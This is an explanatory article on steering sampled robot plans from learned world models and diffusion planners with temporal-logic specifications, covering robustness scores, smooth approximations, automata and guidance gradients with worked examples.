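# Temporal logic in generative planning: steering the sampling of plans from learned models with formal specifications

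## Planning by sampling from a learned model

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating what must happen over time and in what order. Computer scientists have used it since the late 1970s to specify and check programs, and roboticists later adopted it to describe tasks. A generative planner is a learned model that samples whole plans, or sequences of actions. It learns plausible behaviour from recorded examples, but a household may want its robot to follow a rule that nobody had in mind when the examples were recorded, such as "never enter the kitchen until you have been cleaned". Written in temporal logic, this rule can serve as a specification, which is a formula that a plan or a run must satisfy. The specification can steer the sampling without retraining the planner.

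### States, actions and world models

The *state* at a given moment is the information needed to predict what happens next. For a robot that carries things around a house, it includes where the robot stands, the angle of its arm, and where the cup is. An *action* is a command for one time step. A *trajectory* is a sequence of alternating states and actions, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_T, a_T)$. The *planning horizon* $T$ is the number of steps the plan extends ahead.

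A *world model* is a learned model that predicts the next state from the present state and an action. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines it more generally as a probability distribution, $P(s', o', r \mid s, a)$. Given the present state $s$ and an action $a$, the model assigns probabilities to the next state $s'$, the next observation $o'$ (a camera image, for instance) and the reward $r$. A robot with only a camera has no direct access to its state, so the model has to infer it from the images and actions so far. Many current models compress each image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predict the next list rather than the next picture, which takes much less computation. World models go back to a controller that Jürgen Schmidhuber described, which had an extra module for predicting future inputs. In 2018 he and David Ha showed that an agent can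 train entirely inside the simulation that such a model generates.

A planner uses a world model by trying out actions on it. *LaLa-World* (Song, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a person about to set a cup on a table, who imagines possible movements and picks the one that leaves the cup in the right place. The planner first draws many candidate action sequences. For each one, it performs a rollout, in which it applies the world model to the first action, feeds the predicted state back in with the second action, and continues for a fixed number of steps. It scores each candidate by the distance between its last predicted state and an encoded picture of the goal, then keeps the best candidates, draws new ones near them, and repeats the process. The robot executes only the opening actions of the best sequence before observing the world again and planning afresh. Control engineers call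 this model predictive control, or *receding-horizon replanning*, because the end of the plan keeps moving forward along with the robot.

Planners of this kind have become more common since 2025. DINO-WM, JEPA-WMs and Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC all put a learned predictor on top of a frozen vision network. LaLa-World turns numerical commands into phrases such as "move 2 left and 4 up", so that one predictor can work with several robots and simulators. It averaged 72.1% success on five simulated tasks, against 64.6% for JEPA-WMs, 62.3% for DINO-WM and 28.1% for LeWorldModel, although Song and colleagues trained those three models separately for each domain. Fast-JEPA (Chen, 2026) skips the step-by-step rollout while refining candidates and predicts the outcome of each complete sequence directly. It averaged 96.5% success on four tasks and planned 2.41 times as fast as INTACT, a competing system. However,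 a temporal rule may depend on a state in the middle of the sequence, so predicting the outcome directly may be less useful for checking such a rule.

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested world models built on five frozen vision networks and found that, with five-step rollouts, they reliably ranked an expert's actions above random ones only for targets five to ten steps away. The tasks took 16 to 53 steps. Better prediction would not have solved this. Even with the real simulator, which predicts perfectly, success fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five to twenty steps ahead. On distant goals, replanning from fresh observations raised success only from 23% to 30%. Rollouts long enough to reach the goal raised it to 47%, and nearby subgoals taken from an expert's run raised it to 76%. Making a rule hold over a whole task therefore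 depends on the length of the plan as well as its accuracy.

### Three ways to sample a plan

Most random candidates achieve nothing, and a strong optimiser working on a learned model tends to find sequences that exploit the model's errors. That failure led Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, to build Diffuser, an early generative planner. They trained it on whole recorded trajectories, so that drawing a sample is nearly the same as making a plan.

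Diffuser works by *denoising*. During training, a program adds random noise to a clean example and a neural network learns to predict the noise. To generate something new, the sampler starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time until a clean sequence remains. For a sequence of actions $A$ and a current observation $O$, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, write one step as

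$$A^{k-1} = \alpha\left(A^k - \gamma\,\varepsilon_\theta(O, A^k, k) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)\right).$$

Here $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise, $\gamma$ sets how much of it to subtract, the last term inside the brackets adds a little fresh noise, and $\alpha$ rescales the result. The index $k$ counts denoising steps, all of which happen before the robot moves, while $t$ counts steps in the world. We can also read the formula as a noisy step downhill on a landscape where likely action sequences lie low. A specification could then steer the samples toward different action sequences by tilting the landscape.

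Diffuser denoises a table with one column per time step, each holding a state and an action. It fills in all the columns together rather than from left to right, because what a robot should do now depends on where it has to be later. Janner and colleagues fix the start of the plan by repeatedly overwriting its first state with the robot's actual state during denoising, and they can fix a goal at the end in the same way. The robot executes the first action, and then Diffuser plans again. Because the plan contains predicted states, a program can check it directly against a rule about which rooms the robot visits.

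Diffusion Policy, by Chi and colleagues, takes in recent camera images and denoises only actions, not states, which makes sampling faster. With ten denoising steps instead of the hundred used in training, a plan took about 0.1 seconds on an ordinary graphics card. The robot carries out part of each predicted action sequence before the policy predicts a new one. Across 15 manipulation tasks, the policy beat earlier methods by 46.9% on average. Its behaviour in a block-pushing task matters more for steering. The robot can go round a T-shaped block on the left or the right, and the policy learned both routes and committed to one in each run. If a user objects to the left-hand route, the right-hand one can be selected instead. But because the output contains no states, a rule such as "stay away from the stove" cannot be applied until a world model predicts where the actions lead.

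Many newer robot policies replace diffusion with *flow matching*. The network learns a velocity field that carries noise to data, and the sampler follows that field from a random starting point without adding more noise. *VINE* (2026) treats diffusion and flow matching as forms of one iterative process and favors flow matching because it typically needs fewer steps.

An *autoregressive* policy works more like a language model writing one word after another. *SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025) studies navigation policies that choose from a small set of discrete actions: move forward or back, step sideways, turn, or stop. At each step, a transformer network scores every action, the scores become probabilities, and the policy picks one action. A rule can therefore act on each choice separately, by lowering an action's probability or setting it to zero. However, the robot cannot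 take back an early action that later turns out to be a mistake, whereas Diffuser revises the whole plan at every denoising step.

*Strengthening Generative Robot Policies through Predictive World Modeling* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2025) combines sampling with a world model, which ranks actions proposed by a diffusion policy. On a real robot pushing a T-shaped block, success rose from five runs in ten to seven in ten. This is encouraging, but there were too few runs to rely on the result.

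### What a formula can express that a goal cannot

The building blocks of a temporal logic formula are propositions, basic statements about one moment that are true or false: the robot is in the kitchen, the oven is on. The ordinary connectives "not", "and", "or" and "implies" join them. Four further operators, which Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, set out in their survey, bring in time:

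- *Always* (□) means now and at every later step. The robot is always outside the nursery while it carries a knife.
- *Eventually* (◇) means at some step, now or later. The dishwasher is eventually running.
- *Next* (○) means at the step immediately after this one. If the smoke alarm sounds, the oven is off at the next step.
- *Until* (U) joins two conditions: the first holds at every step before the one at which the second comes true. The robot is outside the kitchen until it has been cleaned, or ¬kitchen U cleaned.

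The usual definition of "until" requires the cleaning to happen eventually, so a robot that sits in the hall all day without being washed violates the formula, even though it does no harm. Kapoor and colleagues wanted to permit that case, so their ordering rule lets a plan either avoid the second region until it reaches the first or avoid the second region forever. The operators can also be nested. *LTLDoG* (Feng, Luan and colleagues, 2024) uses the formula ¬p₃ U (p₅ ∧ (¬p₂ U p₀)), which requires a plan to keep out of region 3 until it reaches region 5, and from then on to keep out of region 2 until it reaches region 0.

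Linear temporal logic (LTL) applies to infinite sequences, which suits a machine that never stops. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of an agent that must visit two offices infinitely often. A sampled plan ends, so Feng and colleagues use LTLf, the version for finite sequences, where "eventually" means by the end of the plan. The formula "always eventually in the office" requires endless return visits in LTL, but in LTLf it holds whenever the robot is in the office at the last step, wherever it spent the rest of the plan.

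Signal temporal logic (STL) adds time bounds and conditions on real-valued quantities, such as "the bath water stays below 40 degrees for the next ten minutes". *Temporal Logic Guidance for Action-Only Diffusion Policies with World Models* (Zoellner, Manganaris and Paleja, 2026) uses it to keep a can within five degrees of upright. STL has no "next" operator, because continuous time has no next moment. STL also defines robustness, a number whose sign shows whether a trajectory satisfies a formula and whose size gives the margin. LTL and LTLf formulas translate into automata, finite machines that read a trajectory step by step and track progress towards satisfying the formula.

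A planner can already be given a goal, but a goal fixes only where the trajectory ends, not the order of events on the way. Feng and colleagues tested this on a four-legged robot in two real rooms. In one of them, a mock apartment, the robot had to unload in the kitchen before it could use a narrow passageway with people sitting along it. Plain Diffuser reached its goal in every run but never satisfied the formula. With guidance from the formula, the rates of reaching the goal and satisfying the formula were both about 92% in the apartment and 96% in an office. These rates somewhat overstate the method's performance, because Feng and colleagues had picked feasible plans for the runs. Across all raw plans in simulation, 85.8% satisfied their formulas, against 2.9% for Diffuser. Diffuser was not given the formula, so its zero success rate in the real rooms shows only that reaching a goal is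 little evidence of what route was taken.

Scoring candidates by their distance to the goal can make planning worse. Alrasheed and colleagues point out that this score assumes every good action brings the robot closer to the target. A robot that must be cleaned first may have to move further away.

A reward has a different limitation, because the standard reward in reinforcement learning depends only on the current state and action. If the state records only the robot's position, entering the kitchen earns the same reward whether or not the robot has been cleaned, and separate bonuses for the cleaning and the kitchen add up to the same total in either order. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that, for each of the three kinds of task it considers, there are environments and tasks that no reward based only on the current state and action can capture. The usual fix is to add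 memory to the state. Manganaris and colleagues describe methods that attach the automaton's current position to the robot's state, so that "in the hall, cleaned" and "in the hall, not yet cleaned" become different states and can earn different rewards.

### Steering after training, and where to count success

Much of the work that combines temporal logic with robot learning uses the formula during training, either as a source of reward or as an extra term in the loss when a policy learns to imitate demonstrations. A new rule then usually requires retraining, unless the policy learned to take formulas as input. Kapoor and colleagues object that retraining large policies takes a lot of data and computation, and that training alone can hardly guarantee such a policy will never break the rule, because it picks its actions at random.

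Inference-time methods change how plans are sampled without changing the planner's weights. Zoellner and colleagues motivate this with a robot loading a dishwasher. One user wants the dishes far apart so that nothing breaks, another wants them packed tightly, and the same policy has to serve both. One variant of LTLDoG is a borderline case because it trains a second network on formulas beforehand, although the planner itself stays unchanged.

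Janner and colleagues give the common form of all this as

$$\tilde p(\tau) \propto p(\tau)\,h(\tau),$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the learned probability of a trajectory and $h(\tau)$ says how well the trajectory meets the new demand. If $h$ merely favours satisfying plans, the result is soft guidance, and violations remain possible. If $h$ is zero for every violating plan, the formula acts as a hard constraint, at least as judged by whatever model does the checking. Either way $p(\tau)$ stays in the product. Steering works best when the planner already gives some probability to the behaviour that the formula requires, and Feng and colleagues accordingly recommend training data with a wide variety of complex paths.

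Satisfaction can be measured in two ways. *Planned satisfaction* is the share of generated plans that satisfy the formula. *Executed satisfaction* is the share of runs in a real or simulated environment that satisfy it. Papers do not always make clear which one they report, and the word "rollout" can mislead because it means a prediction in the work on world models but an executed run in LTLDoG. Feng and colleagues report both measures for simulated mazes. Their LTLDoG-S computes the guidance directly from the formula, and LTLDoG-R gets it from the second network. On the formulas used to train that network, the results were as follows.

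| Maze and horizon | Diffuser: planned / executed | LTLDoG-S: planned / executed | LTLDoG-R: planned / executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped, 256 steps | 31.1% / 31.0% | 83.8% / 57.6% | 56.3% / 51.3% |
| Medium, 384 steps | 15.0% / 13.4% | 77.9% / 31.8% | 51.8% / 39.5% |
| Large, 512 steps | 13.5% / 12.8% | 73.8% / 32.6% | 66.9% / 47.4% |

In the large maze, LTLDoG-S's satisfaction rate falls by more than half between planning and execution. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the low-level controller not following the sampled path exactly, and to some formulas being impossible to satisfy in execution given the walls and the starting point, even when the plan satisfies them. LTLDoG-S has the higher planned satisfaction rate in all three mazes, but LTLDoG-R has the higher executed rate in the two larger ones, probably because LTLDoG-S's direct guidance pushes plans away from paths the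 robot can follow. Feng and colleagues list keeping LTLDoG-S's samples close to the training data as future work.

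## Turning a formula into a score or an automaton

To apply a rule such as "never enter the kitchen until you have been cleaned", a program that samples plans needs a procedure that takes a plan and returns a verdict or a number. One common procedure computes robustness, a score for the whole plan. Another runs an automaton along the plan and tracks how much of the formula the plan has satisfied so far. Both require an exact definition of when a formula is true.

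### When a formula is true

De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, build every LTLf formula from one short grammar:

$$\varphi ::= p \mid \neg\varphi \mid \varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2 \mid \bigcirc\varphi \mid \varphi_1\, U\, \varphi_2.$$

The bars separate the allowed forms, so a formula is either a proposition $p$ or a combination of smaller formulas. The other operators are abbreviations: ◇φ is short for "true U φ", and □φ is short for ¬◇¬φ, "it never happens that φ is false". For a plan with steps 0 to $T$, these rules settle the truth of a formula at step $i$:

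- $p$ is true if the proposition holds at step $i$.
- ¬φ is true if φ is false, and φ₁ ∧ φ₂ is true if both parts are.
- ○φ is true if step $i$ is not the last one and φ is true at step $i+1$.
- φ₁ U φ₂ is true if φ₂ is true at some step $j$ between $i$ and $T$, and φ₁ is true at every step from $i$ up to but not including $j$.

A plan satisfies a formula that is true at step 0.

Some formulas behave unexpectedly at the end of a finite plan. Take the rule "whenever the smoke alarm sounds, the oven is off at the next step". If the alarm sounds at the last step, the plan violates the rule because there is no next step. A "weak next", written ¬○¬φ, avoids this because it is always true at the last step. De Giacomo and Vardi also show that ◇□φ, "from some point on, always φ", and □◇φ both constrain only the last step. The rule □(ψ → ◇φ), "every ψ is followed by a φ", keeps its usual meaning.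 A finite plan is always enough to decide whether a formula holds, whereas refuting "eventually" over an infinite sequence can require inspecting all of it, as Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) note in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*.

For STL, Giacomarra, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models*, use the grammar

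$$\varphi ::= \text{true} \mid g(s(t)) > 0 \mid \neg\varphi \mid \varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2 \mid \varphi_1\, U_{[a,b]}\, \varphi_2,$$

where $s$ is the trajectory and $g$ turns a state into a number, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The window $[a,b]$ counts from the current time $t$. Each form has a truth condition and a matching rule for the robustness $\rho$:

| Formula | True at time $t$ if | Robustness at time $t$ |
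|---|---|---|
| $g(s) > 0$ | $g(s(t)) > 0$ | $g(s(t))$ |
| ¬φ | φ is false at $t$ | $-\rho(\varphi, t)$ |
| φ ∧ ψ | both are true at $t$ | the smaller of the two scores |
| φ ∨ ψ | at least one is true at $t$ | the larger of the two scores |
| □ φ over $[a,b]$ | φ is true throughout the window | the minimum of φ's score over the window |
| ◇ φ over $[a,b]$ | φ is true somewhere in the window | the maximum of φ's score over the window |
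| φ U ψ over $[a,b]$ | ψ is true at some $t'$ in the window, and φ is true from $t$ until $t'$ | the maximum over $t'$ of the smaller of ψ's score at $t'$ and φ's lowest score from $t$ to $t'$ |

In the last row, LTLf does not require φ to hold at the moment $t'$ itself, but many STL papers do, including *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (Yüksel and Aksaray, 2026). Suppose the cleaning station stands just inside the kitchen door. A robot can satisfy "not in the kitchen until cleaned" under the LTLf convention, but never under the other one. Giacomarra and colleagues leave $t'$ out of the truth condition but include it in the score. This makes no difference for a signal that changes continuously, but a plan made of separate steps can satisfy the rule and still get a negative score.

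### Scoring a plan

A four-step plan can be scored against the formula "always clear of obstacles, and eventually at the goal". Clearance is the robot's distance in metres from the nearest obstacle. The goal score is the radius of the goal region minus the robot's distance from the region's centre, so it is positive inside the region.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
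| Goal score | −3 | −1.5 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

"Always clear" scores the minimum of the first row, 0.1. "Eventually at the goal" scores the maximum of the second row, 0.2. The "and" takes the smaller of these, so the plan's robustness is 0.1.

Giacomarra and colleagues state that positive robustness implies that the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative robustness implies that it does not. A score of exactly zero proves neither. The size of the score is the amount of error the verdict can tolerate, so here the verdict stands as long as every number in the table is off by less than 0.1. The score does not account for what happens between the steps, so a fast robot could still clip a corner between steps 2 and 3.

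The minimum also compares quantities that may have different units. If a tilt condition is met with 3 degrees to spare and another condition with 0.1 metres to spare, the score is 0.1, although the tilt margin may be the tighter one in practice. *SparseMax-∂STL* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by dividing each distance or speed margin by its threshold.

A sampler can try to improve a plan by following the gradient of its score, but robustness has a serious weakness here because its gradient depends on only one number at a time. The score of 0.1 is the clearance at step 3, so its derivative is 1 with respect to that clearance and 0 with respect to the other seven numbers. The gradient pushes the robot away from the obstacle at step 3 and contains no information about the goal. If the push raises that clearance above 0.2, the goal score at step 4 becomes the smallest relevant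 number, and the gradient then depends only on that score. Kogkalidis (2026), in *Backward through Time, Algebraically*, finds that for formulas and plans of any length, one proposition at one time step receives all of the feedback. When a world model predicts the states from the actions, the earlier actions do receive a gradient, but only through their effect on that one state.

### Smoothing the minimum and the maximum

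The usual remedy is to replace each maximum and minimum with a smooth approximation based on the log-sum-exp function:

$$\operatorname{smax}_\beta(x_1,\ldots,x_n) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\beta x_i}, \qquad \operatorname{smin}_\beta(x_1,\ldots,x_n) = -\operatorname{smax}_\beta(-x_1,\ldots,-x_n).$$

As the sharpness $\beta$ grows, both functions approach the true maximum and minimum. Every input now receives part of the gradient. At $\beta = 2$, the four clearances in the example receive about 10%, 28%, 42% and 19% of it, so the closest approach still has the most influence.

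The price is an error in the score, and it can be large enough to flip the sign. At sharpness 2, the smooth minimum of the clearances is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left(e^{-1.6} + e^{-0.6} + e^{-0.2} + e^{-1.0}\right) \approx -0.33,$$

so a plan that never touches an obstacle looks unsafe. The smooth maximum errs in the other direction. Let the robot stop just short of the goal, so that the goal scores are −3, −1.5, −0.4 and −0.1. Then

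$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left(e^{-6} + e^{-3} + e^{-0.8} + e^{-0.2}\right) \approx +0.14,$$

and the plan appears to reach the goal when it never does. This is the more dangerous mistake.

The smooth maximum exceeds the true one by at most $\ln(n)/\beta$, and the smooth minimum falls short by at most the same amount. Both errors reach this bound when all $n$ values are equal. At sharpness 2, the bound is 0.69 for four steps and 3.1 for 512. Reducing it to 0.1 for 512 steps requires a sharpness of about 62. But a sharper function also concentrates the gradient on fewer steps, as the true maximum and minimum do. At sharpness 10, both values in the example have the right sign, at about 0.09 and −0.10, but step 3 receives 87% of the gradient from the clearances. In practice, people often start with a low sharpness and raise it during optimisation.

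Kogkalidis points out that the error grows with duration. A robot that stays exactly one metre from every obstacle should score 1 however long it drives. At sharpness 2, the smooth minimum scores it $1 - \ln(n)/2$ over $n$ steps, which turns negative once the plan has eight steps. Similarly, the score for "eventually" rises with every step that the robot fails to arrive.

For a single operator with a fixed number of steps, a wrong sign does not harm the steering, because subtracting a constant from the score leaves the gradient unchanged. The sign matters when a program accepts a plan because its smooth score is positive. Damera and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated wheeled robot that had to stay out of a red zone until it had visited a green one. They started an optimiser from a path that cut slightly into the red zone and required the smooth score to be at least zero. The optimiser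 returned a path that went 5.8 centimetres into the red zone.

"Until" makes this mistake especially likely. Damera and colleagues also simulated a robot arm that had to stay out of a zone in front of a person until it had picked up a part. The arm dipped into the zone on its way and then waited for the one-second window in which it could pick. Any of the 51 time steps in the window could count as the moment of picking, but the earlier dip gave them all the same negative score. The smooth maximum overestimates most when all the scores are equal. The exact robustness was −0.05, but the smooth score was +0.023.

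There are several repairs, and each gives something up:

- A softmax-weighted average can replace the maximum. It never exceeds the true maximum, but Kogkalidis shows that raising one of its inputs can lower the result. At sharpness 2, goal scores of 1 and −5 average to 1.00, and raising the −5 to −0.5 brings the average down to 0.93. The gradient can thus push the robot away from the goal.
- Kogkalidis favours mellowmax, which divides the sum inside the logarithm by $n$. The score then no longer depends on duration, and the gradient still reaches every step. But its version of the minimum lies above the true one. If the clearance at step 3 were −0.1, a collision, mellowmax would still score "always clear" at about +0.27.
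- Damera and colleagues describe a "sound" log-sum-exp, which subtracts $\ln(n)/\beta$ from the smooth maximum and leaves the smooth minimum alone. A positive score then proves satisfaction. However, as the arm's task grew from 10 to 80 seconds, the share of the gradient on the steps inside the zone fell from 0.22 to 0.04, because the steps spent waiting took the rest.
- Their own proposal, sparsemax, gives a weight of exactly zero to every step far enough from the minimum. Its error has a limit that does not grow with the number of steps, a positive score proves satisfaction, and the steps inside the zone kept the whole gradient at both durations.

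Sparsemax looks like the best choice when a positive score has to mean that the plan is safe, but it was also the most pessimistic in the arm experiment, scoring −0.22 where the exact value was −0.05. It can rule out every available plan when space is tight, and a step with zero weight has no influence on the optimiser, even when that step is about to become critical. It is simpler to steer with whatever smooth score works and then check the finished plan with the exact score.

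### Computing the score for long plans

To score a nested formula such as "eventually, always in the dock", a program needs the score of the inner formula, "always in the dock", from every possible starting step. The literature calls this list of scores the robustness trace. STLCG, an early differentiable tool, computed it by stepping backward through the plan, which is slow because the score at each step can't be computed until the score at the following step is known.

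*STLCG++* (Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025) computes all the entries at once. For "eventually", it copies the signal into a square array with one column per starting step, overwrites everything outside the time window with a large negative number, and takes the maximum of each column. On a graphics processor, this cut computing time by about 95% in the JAX software framework and 85% in PyTorch, for plans of up to 512 steps. "Until" needs a three-dimensional array, and on an ordinary processor the JAX version took roughly nine times as long as the old tool. The program can also differentiate the score with respect to the time bounds, so an optimiser can adjust a window such as "between steps 20 and 43" along with the plan.

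Alcan (2026), in *ScanSTL*, avoids the large arrays. For φ U ψ, the program summarises each stretch of the plan with two numbers: $A$, the lowest score of φ in the stretch, and $C$, the best score that the "until" achieves within it. When the program joins an earlier stretch to a later one, it computes the two numbers for the joined stretch as

$$A = \min(A_{\text{early}}, A_{\text{late}}), \qquad C = \max\big(C_{\text{early}},\ \min(A_{\text{early}}, C_{\text{late}})\big).$$

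The formula for $C$ covers both ways to succeed: the "until" completes in the first stretch, or φ holds throughout the first stretch and the "until" completes in the second. The stretches must stay in order but can be grouped in any way, so a processor can combine many pairs at the same time.

Across nine formulas at 512 steps on an ordinary processor, Alcan was on average 243 times faster than STLCG++ at computing the score and 104 times faster at computing its gradient. In a simulation of a robot dog escorting a person, repairing a 500-step plan took about 7 milliseconds with Alcan and 11 seconds with STLCG. STLCG++ had not finished compiling after two minutes at 300 steps. On a graphics processor, Alcan's advantage is smaller for simple formulas, and STLCG++ was still faster for "always" and "eventually" at 128 and 512 steps. Alcan's fast method for "until" works only for the exact score,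 because the rule for combining pairs fails once the minimum and maximum are smooth. Another tool, *GradSTL* (2025), provides smooth scores and their derivatives for machine learning.

These tools also need a convention for windows that run past the end of the plan. Alcan's program ignores the missing steps. If the whole window lies beyond the end, "eventually" scores minus infinity and "always" scores plus infinity, so a plan can pass an "always" rule by ending before the rule applies. STLCG++ lets the user choose a value for the missing steps. For example, the user can repeat the last value, which assumes that the robot stays where it is.

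### Building an automaton

An automaton records progress instead of the margin. For example, the correct automaton for the LTLDoG formula ¬p₃ U (p₅ ∧ (¬p₂ U p₀)), from Feng and colleagues, has five states. The obvious reading of the formula, as a fixed sequence of two stages, is slightly wrong and would give only four: "not yet at 5", "on the way to 0", "done" and "failed".

To build it, we split each "until" into what has to be true now and what remains for later:

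$$\varphi_1\, U\, \varphi_2 \;=\; \varphi_2 \vee \left(\varphi_1 \wedge \bigcirc(\varphi_1\, U\, \varphi_2)\right).$$

Call the whole formula Φ and the inner part Ψ = ¬p₂ U p₀. The regions do not overlap, so the robot is in at most one of them at any step. At the start, the plan still has to satisfy Φ. If the robot enters region 3, neither side of the "or" can be true, and the plan has failed. If the robot enters region 5, this visit may be the one that counts, which leaves Ψ to satisfy, or a later visit may count, which leaves Φ. The automaton has to allow for both, so its next state is "Ψ or Φ".

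From there, entering region 0 completes Ψ and satisfies the formula. Entering region 2 ruins Ψ but leaves Φ intact, which returns the automaton to its initial state. Entering region 3 ruins Φ but leaves Ψ intact, which leads to the fifth state, where the current attempt can still succeed but the robot cannot make another. The table below shows the full automaton, with the next state in each cell.

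| Current state | Region 0 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Region 5 | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (Φ remains) | Start | Start | Failed | Retry possible | Start |
| Retry possible (Ψ or Φ remains) | Done | Start | Last attempt | Retry possible | Retry possible |
| Last attempt (Ψ remains) | Done | Failed | Last attempt | Last attempt | Last attempt |
| Done | Done | Done | Done | Done | Done |
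| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

A plan that visits regions 5, 2, 5 and 0 in that order satisfies the formula, although it enters region 2 after its first visit to region 5. The four-state version would reject this plan. A plan that visits 5, 3 and 2 can no longer satisfy the formula. A plan succeeds only if it ends in "Done", so one that ends in "Retry possible" violates the formula even though it broke no prohibition.

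*Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi) gives a general algorithm of this kind. It first builds a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states. Each state is a set of subformulas that the rest of the plan must satisfy. A standard conversion then makes the automaton deterministic by tracking all the possible states together. In the example, the nondeterministic automaton has three states: Φ remains, Ψ remains, and nothing remains. Their eight subsets are the states of the deterministic automaton. The four subsets that include "nothing remains" all mean success, so they merge into one, leaving five states.

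Each of the two stages can increase the size exponentially in the worst case. Even a simple formula can require a large automaton. A single deterministic automaton for "visit ten regions in any order" needs 1,024 states, one for each set of regions already visited, while the robustness score needs only ten maxima and one minimum. A program can avoid listing all the combinations by running ten small automata side by side. Time bounds also add states, because the automaton has to count steps. For example, "reach a charger within 60 steps" takes about 60 states for the count alone.

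### Margin against progress

Two plans that fail at different stages can have the same robustness score but end in different automaton states. Suppose the robot visits region 5 in the first plan and then misses region 0 by 0.4 metres, while in the second it misses region 5 by 0.4 metres and then reaches region 0. If both plans stay well clear of regions 2 and 3, both have a robustness of −0.4. The automaton ends in "Retry possible" for the first plan and in "Start" for the second. A planner can use these states to determine that the first plan needs only a visit to region 0, while the second still has to visit region 5 and then return to region 0.

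The automaton does not distinguish a miss of one centimetre from a miss of ten metres. Its state changes only when the robot crosses a boundary, so small changes to a plan usually have no effect on it and there is no gradient to follow. Counting the transitions left before "Done" does not fix this. "Retry possible" and "Last attempt" are both one transition away, but the robot can enter region 2 and still reach "Done" only from "Retry possible".

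A planner that chooses one action at a time must base each choice on the automaton's state as well as the robot's, just as a reward must depend on both. At the same spot in the corridor, the robot should head for region 5 if the automaton is in "Start" and for region 0 if it is in "Last attempt". With both states, the planner can rule out an action that leads to "Failed" before the robot takes it. The automaton alone does not show whether enough time remains to reach region 0 or whether a wall stands in the way.

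## Soft guidance: making satisfying plans more likely

Once a program can compute the robustness of a plan, a sampler can favour plans that score well. Janner and colleagues' general recipe multiplies the learned probability $p(\tau)$ of each plan by a factor $h(\tau)$. For soft guidance, the usual factor is an exponential of the robustness $\rho$:

$$\tilde p(\tau) \propto p(\tau)\, e^{\lambda \rho(\tau)}.$$

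The strength $\lambda$ sets how much a higher robustness counts. At zero, the planner samples as it did before.

Suppose that 90% of a planner's samples have a robustness of −1 and the other 10% have +1. After the reweighting, the share of satisfying plans is

$$\frac{0.1\,e^{\lambda}}{0.1\,e^{\lambda} + 0.9\,e^{-\lambda}},$$

which is 45% at strength 1 and 86% at strength 2. Reaching 99% takes a strength of about 3.4, and 99.9% takes about 4.6. No strength reaches 100%, because an exponential is never zero. The right strength also depends on the units. If the margins were ±0.1 instead of ±1, the same 99% would take a strength of about 34.

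The exponential factor keeps growing with a plan's robustness even after the plan satisfies the formula. At strength 3.4, the factor is 30 times as large for a plan with robustness 2 as for a plan with robustness 1, although both satisfy the formula. A robot that has to keep away from the stove may therefore stay close to the opposite wall, where no demonstration went. A factor of 1 for satisfying plans and 0 for all others would avoid this because it doesn't change the relative probabilities of the satisfying plans, but it gives a sampler no gradient to follow.

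### From Bayes' rule to a gradient

Guidance changes the denoising steps so that the model generates plans that satisfy the formula more often. A program could instead draw many finished plans and reweight them, but this is wasteful when few of them satisfy the formula.

Let $\tau^k$ be a plan with $k$ denoising steps left, and $\tau^0$ the finished plan. A diffusion network in effect learns the gradient $\nabla \log p_k(\tau^k)$, the direction in which a small change makes the noisy plan more probable. This gradient is called the *score function* and is unrelated to the robustness score. Negating and rescaling the network's noise estimate gives this gradient.

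To produce satisfying plans, the sampler needs the same gradient for the noisy plans that will end up satisfying the formula. Bayes' rule gives their probability:

$$p_k(\tau^k \mid \text{sat}) = \frac{p_k(\tau^k)\; p_k(\text{sat} \mid \tau^k)}{p(\text{sat})}.$$

The denominator does not depend on the plan, so it disappears when we take the logarithm and differentiate with respect to $\tau^k$:

$$\nabla \log p_k(\tau^k \mid \text{sat}) = \nabla \log p_k(\tau^k) + \nabla \log p_k(\text{sat} \mid \tau^k).$$

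The first term on the right is the planner's own score function. The second is the guidance, the only term that involves the formula.

The second term is hard to compute because satisfaction is a property of the finished plan, and many different finished plans can emerge from the same noisy one. The probability is an average over all of them:

$$p_k(\text{sat} \mid \tau^k) = \int p(\text{sat} \mid \tau^0)\; p(\tau^0 \mid \tau^k)\; d\tau^0.$$

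Estimating this average directly would require finishing the denoising many times from every intermediate plan. Porteous, Parulekar and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Based Posterior Sampling*, note that an exact correction requires solving a computationally demanding control problem for each new objective. In the worst case, exact sampling is intractable even with a perfect network.

### The one-point estimate and its bias

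Practical methods replace the whole range of possible finished plans with one plan, their average. Tweedie's formula computes this average from the score function, which the sampler needs anyway:

$$\hat\tau^0 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}}\left(\tau^k + (1-\bar\alpha_k)\,\nabla \log p_k(\tau^k)\right).$$

Here $\bar\alpha_k$ is close to 1 for an almost clean plan and close to 0 for pure noise. The guidance term then becomes $\lambda \nabla \rho(\hat\tau^0)$, where $\nabla \rho(\hat\tau^0)$ is the gradient of this single estimated plan's robustness.

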